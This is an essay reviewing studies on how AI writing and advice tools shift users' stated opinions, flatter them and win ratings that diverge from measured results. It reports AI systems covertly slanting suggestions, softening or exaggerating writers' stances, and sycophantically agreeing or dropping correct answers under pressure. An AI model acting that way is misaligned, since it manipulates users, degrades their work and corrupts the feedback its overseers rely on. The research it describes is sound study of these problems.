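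Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had said about themselves, such as how confident they were, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate overall. This doesn't fit the explanation that the AI paragraphs were generally more extreme because they expressed the writers' opinions better. About half of the people who preferred the AI paragraphs believed the paragraphs did express their opinions better, and some may have been right about their own.

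AI assistance also made writers seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked at the 10th percentile for confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar narrowing of style across more than 880,000 texts. Rewriting by language models reduced the variation in how complex the writing was by 21 to 50%. The paper also found that the core content survived, which is some reassurance about meaning, but a text can keep its core content and still drift. The teacher's letter drifted in editing even though it is still about closing the high street and still has reservations about it.

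### Which changes writers objected to

Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers how they would feel about AI changing the way they came across. Writers rated their agreement with statements such as "I am okay with AI writing assistance making my writing seem more relevant", where 0 meant strong disagreement and 50 meant ambivalence. The average was 80.8 for seeming clearer and 72.5 for seeming more informative, but 35.0 for seeming more politically extreme. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing their apparent opinions, emotions or background, but it changed all three.

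Writers tended to like the largest changes most. Across the qualities that readers scored on a 100-point scale, the correlation between the size of a shift and writers' tolerance of it was 0.68. So the typical AI paragraph combined a big improvement that its writer wanted, such as more information, with a smaller change that the writer would have rejected on its own. A single choice between two paragraphs can't show that the writer wanted one change but not the other.

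These answers were about hypothetical changes. Nobody told writers that readers had rated their own paragraph 10 points more extreme and then asked whether that was acceptable. A person might object in the abstract to AI making them seem more extreme, but find nothing wrong with the sentence that does it.

In a follow-up with 669 new writers, the researchers showed some of them a pop-up warning before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between versions. One group read that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds, another read that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and a third read all four claims. Writers who saw no message edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own. None of the messages changed either figure significantly.

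Each group had around 160 writers with three paragraphs each, enough to reliably detect a change of about nine percentage points in the preference rate, so the messages could have had smaller effects. The warnings were also too generic to show writers what had changed in their own text. A writer told that AI "tends to" exaggerate still has to find the exaggeration, and most people have little practice at that. Highlighting the sentence where the AI removed a "perhaps" would be a stricter test of whether writers mind.

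### Effects on readers

Röttger and colleagues ran two more experiments, using paragraphs from the main study, to test whether the changes affected readers. In one, a trust game, 802 people read a paragraph and decided how much of 20 pence to send to its author. They were told the author would receive triple that amount and could return some. On average, readers sent 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the other, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposal on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the writer's side than the writers' own paragraphs did.

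The effects on trust and persuasion were both larger when the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer more. The researchers compared the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the largest differences in reader ratings and the 200 with the smallest. Among the pairs with the smallest differences, the AI version earned 0.58 pence more trust than the original and was no more persuasive. Among those with the largest, it earned 2.49 pence more trust and moved opinions 2.87 points further.

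The experiments are good evidence that readers respond to the AI's changes as a whole, but they don't isolate whether shifting a writer's stance makes the writing more persuasive. The ranking averaged over 20 qualities, including clarity and informativeness, so a pair could count as heavily distorted simply because the AI version was much better written. AI also changed weak paragraphs the most, so the heavily changed pairs probably contained more poor originals, which would have persuaded few people anyway.

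### More neutral or more opinionated?

Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy AI use was associated with neutral essays, while Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people sound more extreme. The two experiments differed in almost every way that could affect which direction the writing shifted.

| | Abdulhai and colleagues | Röttger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An essay on whether money leads to happiness | A paragraph of opinion on a specific British policy |
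| What the model knew of the writer's view | Whatever the writer chose to type, sometimes nothing | A numerical rating, a list of reasons or a full paragraph |
| Models | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o |
| Comparison | Heavy users with other people, who wrote alone | Each writer's AI-assisted paragraph with their own |
| Measure | GPT-4o's label of for, against or neutral | Blind readers' ratings on 100-point scales |

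The most important difference is probably how much the model is told about the writer's view. A model tends to survey both sides when it is given only a debatable question, but when it is given a stance and some reasons for it, it can write a confident case without the hesitations the writer would have included. The exaggeration was strongest when writers had supplied a list of reasons. Such a list usually contains the points in favour of the writer's position and leaves out their doubts, so the model can't preserve them.

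The questions also invite different answers. "Up to a point" is a natural reply to whether money leads to happiness, but it is harder to give that reply to a proposal to make vaccination compulsory. The model could back the reply about money with well-known research. In two of the published essays, it cited a 2010 study by the Princeton University researchers Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that the emotional benefits of income levelled off at around $75,000 a year.

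Part of the conflict could also come from the measures, because the share of neutral texts and the average extremity can rise together. Suppose ten writers each write a mildly supportive paragraph, 15 points from the middle of the scale. With AI, four paragraphs become neutral and six move to 35 points from the middle. The share of neutral paragraphs rises from zero to 40%, and the average distance from the middle rises from 15 to 21 points. Researchers would report that AI makes people noncommittal if they counted neutral texts, but extreme if they averaged the distances.

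Differences between the models are a less likely explanation. Röttger and colleagues tested three models from different companies, and these never produced significant shifts in opposite directions. Abdulhai and colleagues gave participants only GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that might behave differently, so those participants' results can't be compared across models. All four models are well over a year old, and current ones may produce more or less drift.

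Writers' reactions may also depend on the direction of the change. The weights that Röttger and colleagues derived from their survey for a later experiment suggest that about 69% of writers objected to AI making their stance seem more extreme, while about 45% objected to it seeming more moderate. If this holds elsewhere, people will more readily forgive an assistant that softens their opinions than one that exaggerates them.

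Other studies have found that AI edits shifted writing towards one side of an issue. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise the older student essays, the edits tended to favour self-driving cars. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that edits to posts tended to favour one side on most topics.

A model that moves all writing towards one side of an issue can make a text look more moderate or more extreme, depending on where the writer started. If a model moves every text 10 points towards supporting self-driving cars on a 100-point scale, an opponent's text goes from 30 to 40 and seems more moderate, while a supporter's goes from 70 to 80 and seems more extreme. With equal numbers of each, the average extremity wouldn't change, even though every text had shifted. Researchers can detect the shift only if they record which side each person started on.

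## Is the drift unnoticed, tolerated or wanted?

The retired teacher may have given a thumbs-up because she missed the softer ending, accepted it in exchange for clearer prose or less work, or liked it better. The reason matters because a warning might help someone who missed the change, while someone who prefers it may not need help.

Two tests would separate these explanations. The first is to show the teacher the sentence where the chatbot changed "drop the plan" to "delay the plan". Her rating should fall if she had missed the change and stay the same if she had tolerated or wanted it. The second is to offer her a version that reads just as smoothly but tells the council to drop the plan. She will take it if she had only tolerated the softer ending and refuse it if she wanted that ending. Each existing experiment covers only part of this.

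### Suggestions with a hidden slant

The best evidence that people miss drift comes from autocomplete, where an AI suggests the next words as someone types. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without AI suggestions. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whenever they paused for a second or two. The researchers had secretly set the model to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

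Independent judges read the posts sentence by sentence and found that people in each assisted group were about twice as likely as those in the unassisted group to argue the model's side. Laziness explains only part of this difference. On average, people with the assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The lean toward the model's side persisted among people who spent four to six minutes writing, though it was about half as large as among those who spent less than 160 seconds.

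People's opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable model and 0.19 with the critical one.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the model said its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed, 30% did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about 20% of those who disagreed thought the assistant had affected their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed.

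Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with suggestions that favoured it. The people given these suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the suggestions favoured than people who wrote alone. Opinions also shifted among the about 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

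The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received slanted suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone did not. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

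These slants were deliberately strong. In the social media experiment, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side. An ordinary assistant with a mild lean would probably shift people's opinions less, but its lean would also be harder to spot. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so participants' opinions may have shifted back later.

### When the writer's opinion moves too

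A text can start to seem more faithful to its writer's opinion if that opinion moves towards the text. Suppose the teacher's support for closing the high street is 10 out of 100, and her AI-edited letter reads like the work of someone at 40. If working on the letter moves her own view to 20, the gap between her view and the letter falls from 30 points to 20. She should then rate the letter as a better statement of her opinion, even though it hasn't changed and is no closer to what she would have written alone.

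Results from the social media experiment suggest that this explains only part of the satisfaction. The slanted models shifted what people wrote by about 0.5 standard deviations and their survey answers by about 0.2. The two scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but opinions seem to have moved less than half as far as the writing. Most of the gap between people's writing and their opinions would have remained for them to notice.

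People's memories of their earlier opinions may shift as well. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, in case asking earlier made them feel bound by their answers. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so their earlier opinions should have been about the same across groups, but the slanted models had shifted the remembered opinions by 0.14 standard deviations. Asking the teacher afterwards what she used to think would therefore give a baseline that the chatbot had already influenced.

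The effect might also build up with use. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. The study measured judgements rather than people's own writing, so it is only indirect evidence about regular users of a writing assistant.

Nobody has established why co-writing changes opinions. Williams-Ceci suggested three possibilities to Dolan. People might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the model's arguments easier to recall. The third best fits the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, since they had seen the arguments without adopting the words. But the suggestions could still have changed what they wrote, so the other two remain possible.

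Interviews suggest how this happens. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with slanted AI suggestions, then replayed each session and asked what they had been thinking. Many had stopped working out what they thought and instead checked whether they agreed with each suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they hadn't been influenced, because they had turned some suggestions down.

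People agree with many sentences that they don't particularly want to say. The teacher might accept a suggested sentence about lost trade and never get round to mentioning her disabled neighbour. Bhat and colleagues found signs of this in the records of 1,291 people from the earlier social media experiment. The topics the model suggested predicted the topics in people's posts, even after accounting for the suggested text they had accepted. Writers could reject any suggestion they saw, but they didn't know which other ideas the model could have suggested.

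### Choice blindness

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen, or sometimes the other one, and asked for the reasons for their choice. To make the swap, the experimenter hid a second card with the other face behind the visible one, as Lund University's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) illustrates.

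A later paper, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, gives the figures. The experimenter swapped three of the 15 choices. People didn't object to 87% of the swaps at the time, and they still hadn't detected 70% by the end. Some people justified their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

People can also fail to notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to reverse people's answers on a paper survey. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently against what they had said moments earlier. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes from earlier work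 that people can even come to like an option more after it has replaced the one they chose. A rater's standard can also shift in this way.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the method on the kind of comparison that AI developers use to collect preference data. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After ten of the choices, Wu showed them the answer they had supposedly chosen on a new page and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and all 18 objections came from 11 people.

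In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus shining like a bright star. The next page showed the answer the participant had not chosen, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

This result gives limited reason to worry about preference data, because the swap came after the participant had chosen. The recorded choice was correct, and an ordinary annotation system would not swap the answers at all. The experiment shows how weakly people held their preferences, but it doesn't measure how many recorded preferences are wrong. Many of the preferences were probably weak to begin with, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The teacher presumably cares more about her street than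 Wu's participants cared about Lucifer, although the change to her letter is also much smaller than a complete swap.

People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. After the researchers explained the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped, the total reported rose to 92.1%. Ten people said nothing during the experiment but later identified an average of 6.7 swaps each. Nine of them had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choices they knew weren't theirs.

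Someone could pass the later test by remembering which picture they had chosen, without having noticed the swap when it happened. But 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changes before the researchers explained them, and people's pupils widened at swapped pictures even when they didn't object. When the original study faced a similar challenge, Johansson had told the British Psychological Society that interviews with participants afterwards confirmed the effect was real and that they had not simply been afraid to speak up. The interviews and the pupil measurements come from different experiments, so both findings could be right.

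The gap between Wu's 9% and the 56.4% found by Grassi and colleagues comes partly from how each study counted detections. Wu counted a detection only when someone explicitly said that the answer was not the one they had chosen. Grassi and colleagues also counted explanations that clearly described the original choice. Wu found some explanations like that but classed them separately, and 40% of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The 9% is therefore better read as the share of swaps people reported than as the share they noticed.

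A user who notices that a chatbot has changed their conclusion may assume that they explained themselves badly or that the tool works this way, and still click thumbs-up.

### Accepting the change, or preferring it

Some writers notice the drift and accept it. After watching the replay, one person Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they had "deviated from my original neutral stance, but I was fine with it", and felt they could always have taken a suggestion back. Another said they would probably have given a different reason for thinking social media harmful. They also accepted a suggestion they knew was not in their own words because they liked how it was written.

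Saved effort explains less than it seems to, at least for autocomplete. In the logs that Bhat and colleagues analysed, people took about 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% faster, because they spent so much time reading suggestions. Some said that judging a sentence was easier than inventing one, so the work may have felt lighter even though it took nearly as long. Saved effort also can't explain the preferences that Röttger and colleagues recorded, because the writers had already finished their own paragraphs.

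Because their warnings failed, Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the drift. The warnings were too general to support that conclusion. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants moved towards the model even after being warned about bias in the tool they were using. A failed warning is therefore compatible with people missing the drift, tolerating it or wanting it.

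There is better evidence that many writers prefer the new version. In 1,477 of the 4,503 comparisons in the main study by Röttger and colleagues, about a third, writers preferred the AI paragraph and said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. In another 1,358, they preferred the AI paragraph but didn't give that reason. These writers may have liked its clarity and tolerated or missed any change in stance.

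These explanations have limits, because the writers picked their reasons from a list and "it reflects my opinion better" is an easy option to tick. The choice blindness experiments also show that people can give sincere-sounding reasons for things they never chose. But these limits don't justify dismissing a third of the comparisons, since some people can't easily put their opinions into words but recognise a good statement of them when they see it.

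### When does approval settle the matter?

If the teacher sees the softer ending and still prefers it, there is a good case that nothing has gone wrong. She is the one who has to stand by the letter. People revise letters after talking to friends or reading the news, and nobody calls the result a distortion. Her first draft may not reflect her real view either. She may have written it in anger, and the chatbot may have suggested a compromise she would soon have reached on her own. Anyone who overrules her approval must claim to know her mind better than she does, and that would often be an AI company with its own interest in the answer. Overruling users could also be hardest on people who struggle to write, since their unaided drafts may reflect their views least accurately.

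One argument against relying on users' approval is that people's preferences can adjust to what is available. Philosophers call such preferences *adaptive preferences*. In the fable, for example, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they must be sour. An assistant could also raise satisfaction by changing what its users want until they are happy with what it produces.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked through this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. If an AI system can influence what people want, its designers have to decide whether to count people's preferences from before the influence, after it, or both. Suppose the teacher would at first have given her own ending 8 out of 10 and the softer one 5, but after an hour with the chatbot she gives them 6 and 9. The chatbot improved the letter by her later ratings but made it worse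 by her earlier ones. If both sets of ratings must favour a change, the softer ending is ruled out.

But her ratings would be the same if she had changed her mind because a neighbour told her something true about the bus timetable. Requiring her earlier self to agree would then prevent her from learning. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of success for an AI system that can change preferences, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious.

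How a user's opinion changed matters as well as whether it did. The change seems more her own if she weighed an argument that she could recognise as an argument. In a rare test of this, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had one group read the model's arguments as a list before writing. That group's opinions moved less than those of people who met the same slant through autocomplete, so some of the influence came from the way the arguments were delivered. This doesn't prove that the extra influence was illegitimate, because people may have skimmed the list and read the suggestions more closely.

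Another approach is to judge the assistant by the job it was given. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences capture human values poorly, and that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and are agreed on by the people affected. For a copy-editor, a reasonable standard is to leave the conclusion alone unless the writer asks for a change. The teacher had asked only for grammar, so the chatbot did the job badly even if she was pleased. This approach works less well when someone wants help thinking, because a good thinking partner should sometimes change the person's mind.

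Much of the disagreement over paternalism eases if we separate her right to send the letter from how a company uses her approval. She can send whichever version she likes. The company still has to decide whether her thumbs-up is evidence that the chatbot should treat other people's letters the same way, and it doesn't overrule her by deciding that it isn't.

### Ways to test approval

The most natural test is to show people exactly what changed and ask again whether they are satisfied. This would reveal drift that they had missed and would mind. It would not reveal drift that had already changed their opinion, since they would be judging it by the new standard. It would also miss points that people never wrote, such as the one about the neighbour that the teacher would have made if a suggestion about shops hadn't appeared first. People may also reject good edits because they dislike seeing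 their words crossed out. If there are dozens of changes, they may approve them all without reading.

Waiting to see whether people regret the result avoids some of this, because the immediate influence has time to fade. Some chatbot users do later say they regret messages an AI wrote for them. But the teacher can't regret a misunderstanding she never hears about, and the councillor is unlikely to tell her that he has filed her as a conditional supporter. Her memory of what she originally thought may also have shifted. Even if the letter was faithful to her views, she might regret it because it annoyed her neighbours, so regret alone wouldn't be evidence of drift.

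Asking for approval in advance gives a standard that the assistant hasn't influenced, but people answer in the abstract. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study objected to seeming more extreme but accepted paragraphs that made them seem so, and it isn't obvious which response should count. A rule based on the advance answer would also stop people from being persuaded by a good argument they hadn't expected.

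A more demanding test asks whether someone would have approved of the opposite change just as readily. Jakesch and colleagues' experiment comes close to running this test on groups. It assigned models at random, so the two assisted groups should have held similar opinions at the start. They then wrote posts that leaned in opposite directions, and most participants called the suggestions balanced whether or not the model shared their view. If people approve of either slant, their approval is weak evidence of what they thought beforehand. The test is too strict for people who had no firm view, though, since they could accept either version without being misrepresented.

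Drift that passes all of these tests can still mislead readers. Röttger and colleagues point out that if writers welcome the changes, the concern becomes a collective one. Suppose 500 residents write to the council, and the same chatbot nudges most of them from "drop the plan" to "delay it until the buses improve". Each resident might sincerely approve of their own letter. The council would still see a consensus that came largely from the chatbot, and the councillors couldn't learn this from the residents' approval of their letters.

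## Do ratings and measured results also part ways in advice, discussion and coding?

Nobody can check the teacher's letter against an answer key, because the right ending depends on what she thinks. For some other kinds of AI-assisted work, researchers can measure how long a job took, or whether a pupil gets the next question right, and compare the result with what people said about the AI. If ratings miss large differences in these results, they are unlikely to reflect a softened "no".

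In some studies so far, ratings rose as results got worse. In others, ratings stayed level while results changed a great deal, and in a few, ratings moved with the results.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The best evidence that ratings and measured results can point in opposite directions comes from research on personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test the effects of such endorsement.

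In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read either a supportive reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either backed or criticised them. The supportive chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

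Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. They also became more convinced that they were in the right. Their willingness to apologise or make amends was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism.

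Friendliness doesn't explain the preference. In one of the experiments, each verdict came in either a warm, casual style or a neutral, machine-like one, and the style made no significant difference to quality ratings or to willingness to make amends. In another, everyone got identical replies, but some people were told that a human had written theirs. Those people rated the replies 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the replies influenced both groups about equally.

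The preference for the supportive chatbot was also fairly mild. Judging from the confidence interval, its advantage was about a third of a standard deviation. The critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), but the published figures imply that people still gave it about 5 out of 7 for quality.

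Because every participant received either support or criticism, the experiments can't show what people would have done without AI. Any difference in willingness to apologise could arise because the supportive chatbot discouraged apologies, the critical one encouraged them, or both. A neutral reply would not have solved this, since the researchers found that people often took neutrality as support. It is also harder to judge which outcome was worse in the real conflicts than in the imagined ones, where the forum's verdict provides a standard. Nobody heard the other side of the real conflicts, and some people who refused to apologise may have had good reason.

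### The accurate assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth, the default, had no extra instructions.

To measure accuracy, the researchers asked each version factual questions and then had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer. On questions without this pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%, so the differences under pressure reflect how readily each version gave in rather than differences in factual knowledge. To measure satisfaction, they had 200 people each discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

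| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version (five-point scale) | Discussions that lowered the person's confidence in their opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 0.64 higher | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 0.47 higher | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 0.52 higher | 9.7% |

Before statistical adjustment, average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the default. Making the model more agreeable than the default did not raise satisfaction. Ratings for the other three versions did not differ significantly, even though one of them kept a correct answer almost seven times as often as another.

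This evidence is weaker than it looks because accuracy and satisfaction were measured in different tasks. The people discussing the four-day week never saw the model abandon a correct answer, because their question didn't have one. Naveed and Fain say that the result doesn't show people knowingly preferring wrong answers. They connect it with earlier research in which preference data favoured agreement, but their experiment doesn't test that.

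The versions also differed in tone. The accuracy-first version had instructions to be direct, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, while the agreeable versions had instructions to be warm. People may have disliked the curtness rather than the disagreement. The accuracy-first version scored further below the default on respect (0.78 points) than on satisfaction, which would fit this explanation, but could also mean that people feel disagreement is itself disrespectful.

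The loss of confidence could be a good sign, because someone who hears a strong counterargument for the first time should become less sure. If they then rate the conversation lower, a useful discussion gets a worse score. But confidence also fell in nearly a tenth of discussions with the strongly agreeable version, so pushback can't be the only cause. The overall difference between versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

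A separate group of 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using comments from one of the four versions. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. Another AI model graded the quality of the final emails, and the scores did not differ significantly between versions. The adjusted scores were within 0.05 points of one another on a scale from 0 to 5, and the confidence intervals extended to about 0.2 points.

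The email study didn't ask about satisfaction, so it isn't another case of ratings differing from quality. It shows only that the more accurate version didn't produce better emails on two easy tasks. Nearly two-thirds of the writers described their English as advanced, so many of them probably had little to gain.

### Different results, similar ratings

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings and results from the same people on the same task. 24 students received two machine learning programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Each had four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix each program with a chatbot's help.

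Each student used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and a hidden second model flagged the student's mistaken beliefs to them. One chatbot was instructed to go along with the mistakes, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected them.

The researchers scored the repaired programs on new data, using a scale where the original program gets 0% and a fully repaired one gets 100%. Students averaged 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one, and the 4.8% was not significantly better than leaving the program alone. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 71% said they had noticed no difference between them.

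With 24 students, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences in ratings, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest preference for either chatbot. The gap in results may be larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the correcting chatbot had hints drawn from the solutions.

Even so, the correcting chatbot's ratings did not obviously suffer when it disagreed, unlike those of the accuracy-first version in the policy discussions. One reason could be its polite wording. An example response in the paper begins "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". Another could be that hearing your data needs rescaling is less personal than hearing you owe your sister an apology. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that gives the same correction politely and bluntly, on both technical and personal questions.

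Ratings and measured results can also differ because users are rating something other than the AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain in learning but no detectable improvement in student satisfaction. The estimated change in satisfaction was a fall of 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.31 to a rise of 0.10. But the satisfaction scores came from end-of-term evaluations of the course or the instructor, so a student who learned more from the AI might still have given a low score because they disliked the lectures.

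A smaller study, *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), had a similar result with ratings of the software itself. Its two learning platforms received broadly similar ratings, and how trainees worked during practice did not clearly predict how usable or engaging they found the software. That analysis was exploratory, so it can't rule out a connection.

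### Developers who thought they were faster

A trial in software development tested self-report in general, though not reports of satisfaction or values. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. In a later account, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points on average, which implies they believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

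That slowdown is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both estimates are consistent with no change. METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

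Developers who now say that AI saves them time are therefore probably right, whereas those in the first trial were wrong. Developers haven't necessarily become better judges of their own speed, though. One who always believed that AI helped would have been wrong in early 2025 and right a year later because the tools improved. Likewise, a single match between any rating and a measured result doesn't show that the rating tracks results. To show that, researchers need to see the rating fall when the results get worse.

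Self-reports have stayed high. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more *valuable* AI had made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Looking back to March 2025, during the first trial, the median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. Most respondents were not in that trial and did different work, so it doesn't prove them wrong.

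Two details suggest some exaggeration. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at published work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It still considers surveys worth running, because they are cheap and can cover questions that experiments can't. But it recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

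### Where ratings moved with results

In a trial in British classrooms, AI tutoring had both good results and good reviews from tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) compared pupils who got help from a fixed hint, a human tutor alone, or LearnLM, an AI tutoring model that human tutors could override. Pupils with LearnLM answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those with only a fixed hint. The tutors liked working with the model, and one reported being disappointed when a session didn't include its suggestions.

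The tutors also noticed specific failures, and one described overriding the model when pupils became frustrated and lost interest in the question. Their approval is therefore more informative than a general liking for new technology would be. But only 17 tutors completed the surveys, and the confidence intervals for AI-supported and unassisted tutoring overlap. The comparison also doesn't show whether the tutors who liked the model most had the pupils who learned most.

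A five-week trial of a tool for practising therapy skills comes closer to testing whether ratings follow changes in what people do. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), the software randomly varied what students did after each practice session. When they received AI feedback and reflected on particular things they had said, they wrote longer reflections and rated the practice 1.29 points more useful on a seven-point scale than when they reflected on the whole session without feedback.

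However, students also wrote longer reflections when they considered particular remarks without AI feedback, and in that case their usefulness ratings did not rise (the estimate was a fall of 0.55 points, with a wide confidence interval). So the ratings may have depended on the feedback rather than the extra effort. Longer reflections also don't necessarily make students better therapists, and students rated only 91 of the 171 practices.

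Ratings have matched measured results more closely when the questions were narrower. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, had 46 people read articles on a controversial topic and write an essay with AI suggestions. For about half of them, the AI drew only on passages they had highlighted. These writers highlighted more but edited less, which Qin and colleagues interpret as heavier reliance on the AI. They also reported less autonomy, less ownership of the essay and less personal credit for it. Similarly, the heavy AI users who wrote about money and happiness said their essays weren't in their own voice.

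Some chatbot users have found their own ways to check for sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. People described proposing a bad business idea to see if ChatGPT would object, pretending to be someone else, or putting the same question to a rival model. Each test gives users a comparison that an ordinary rating lacks.

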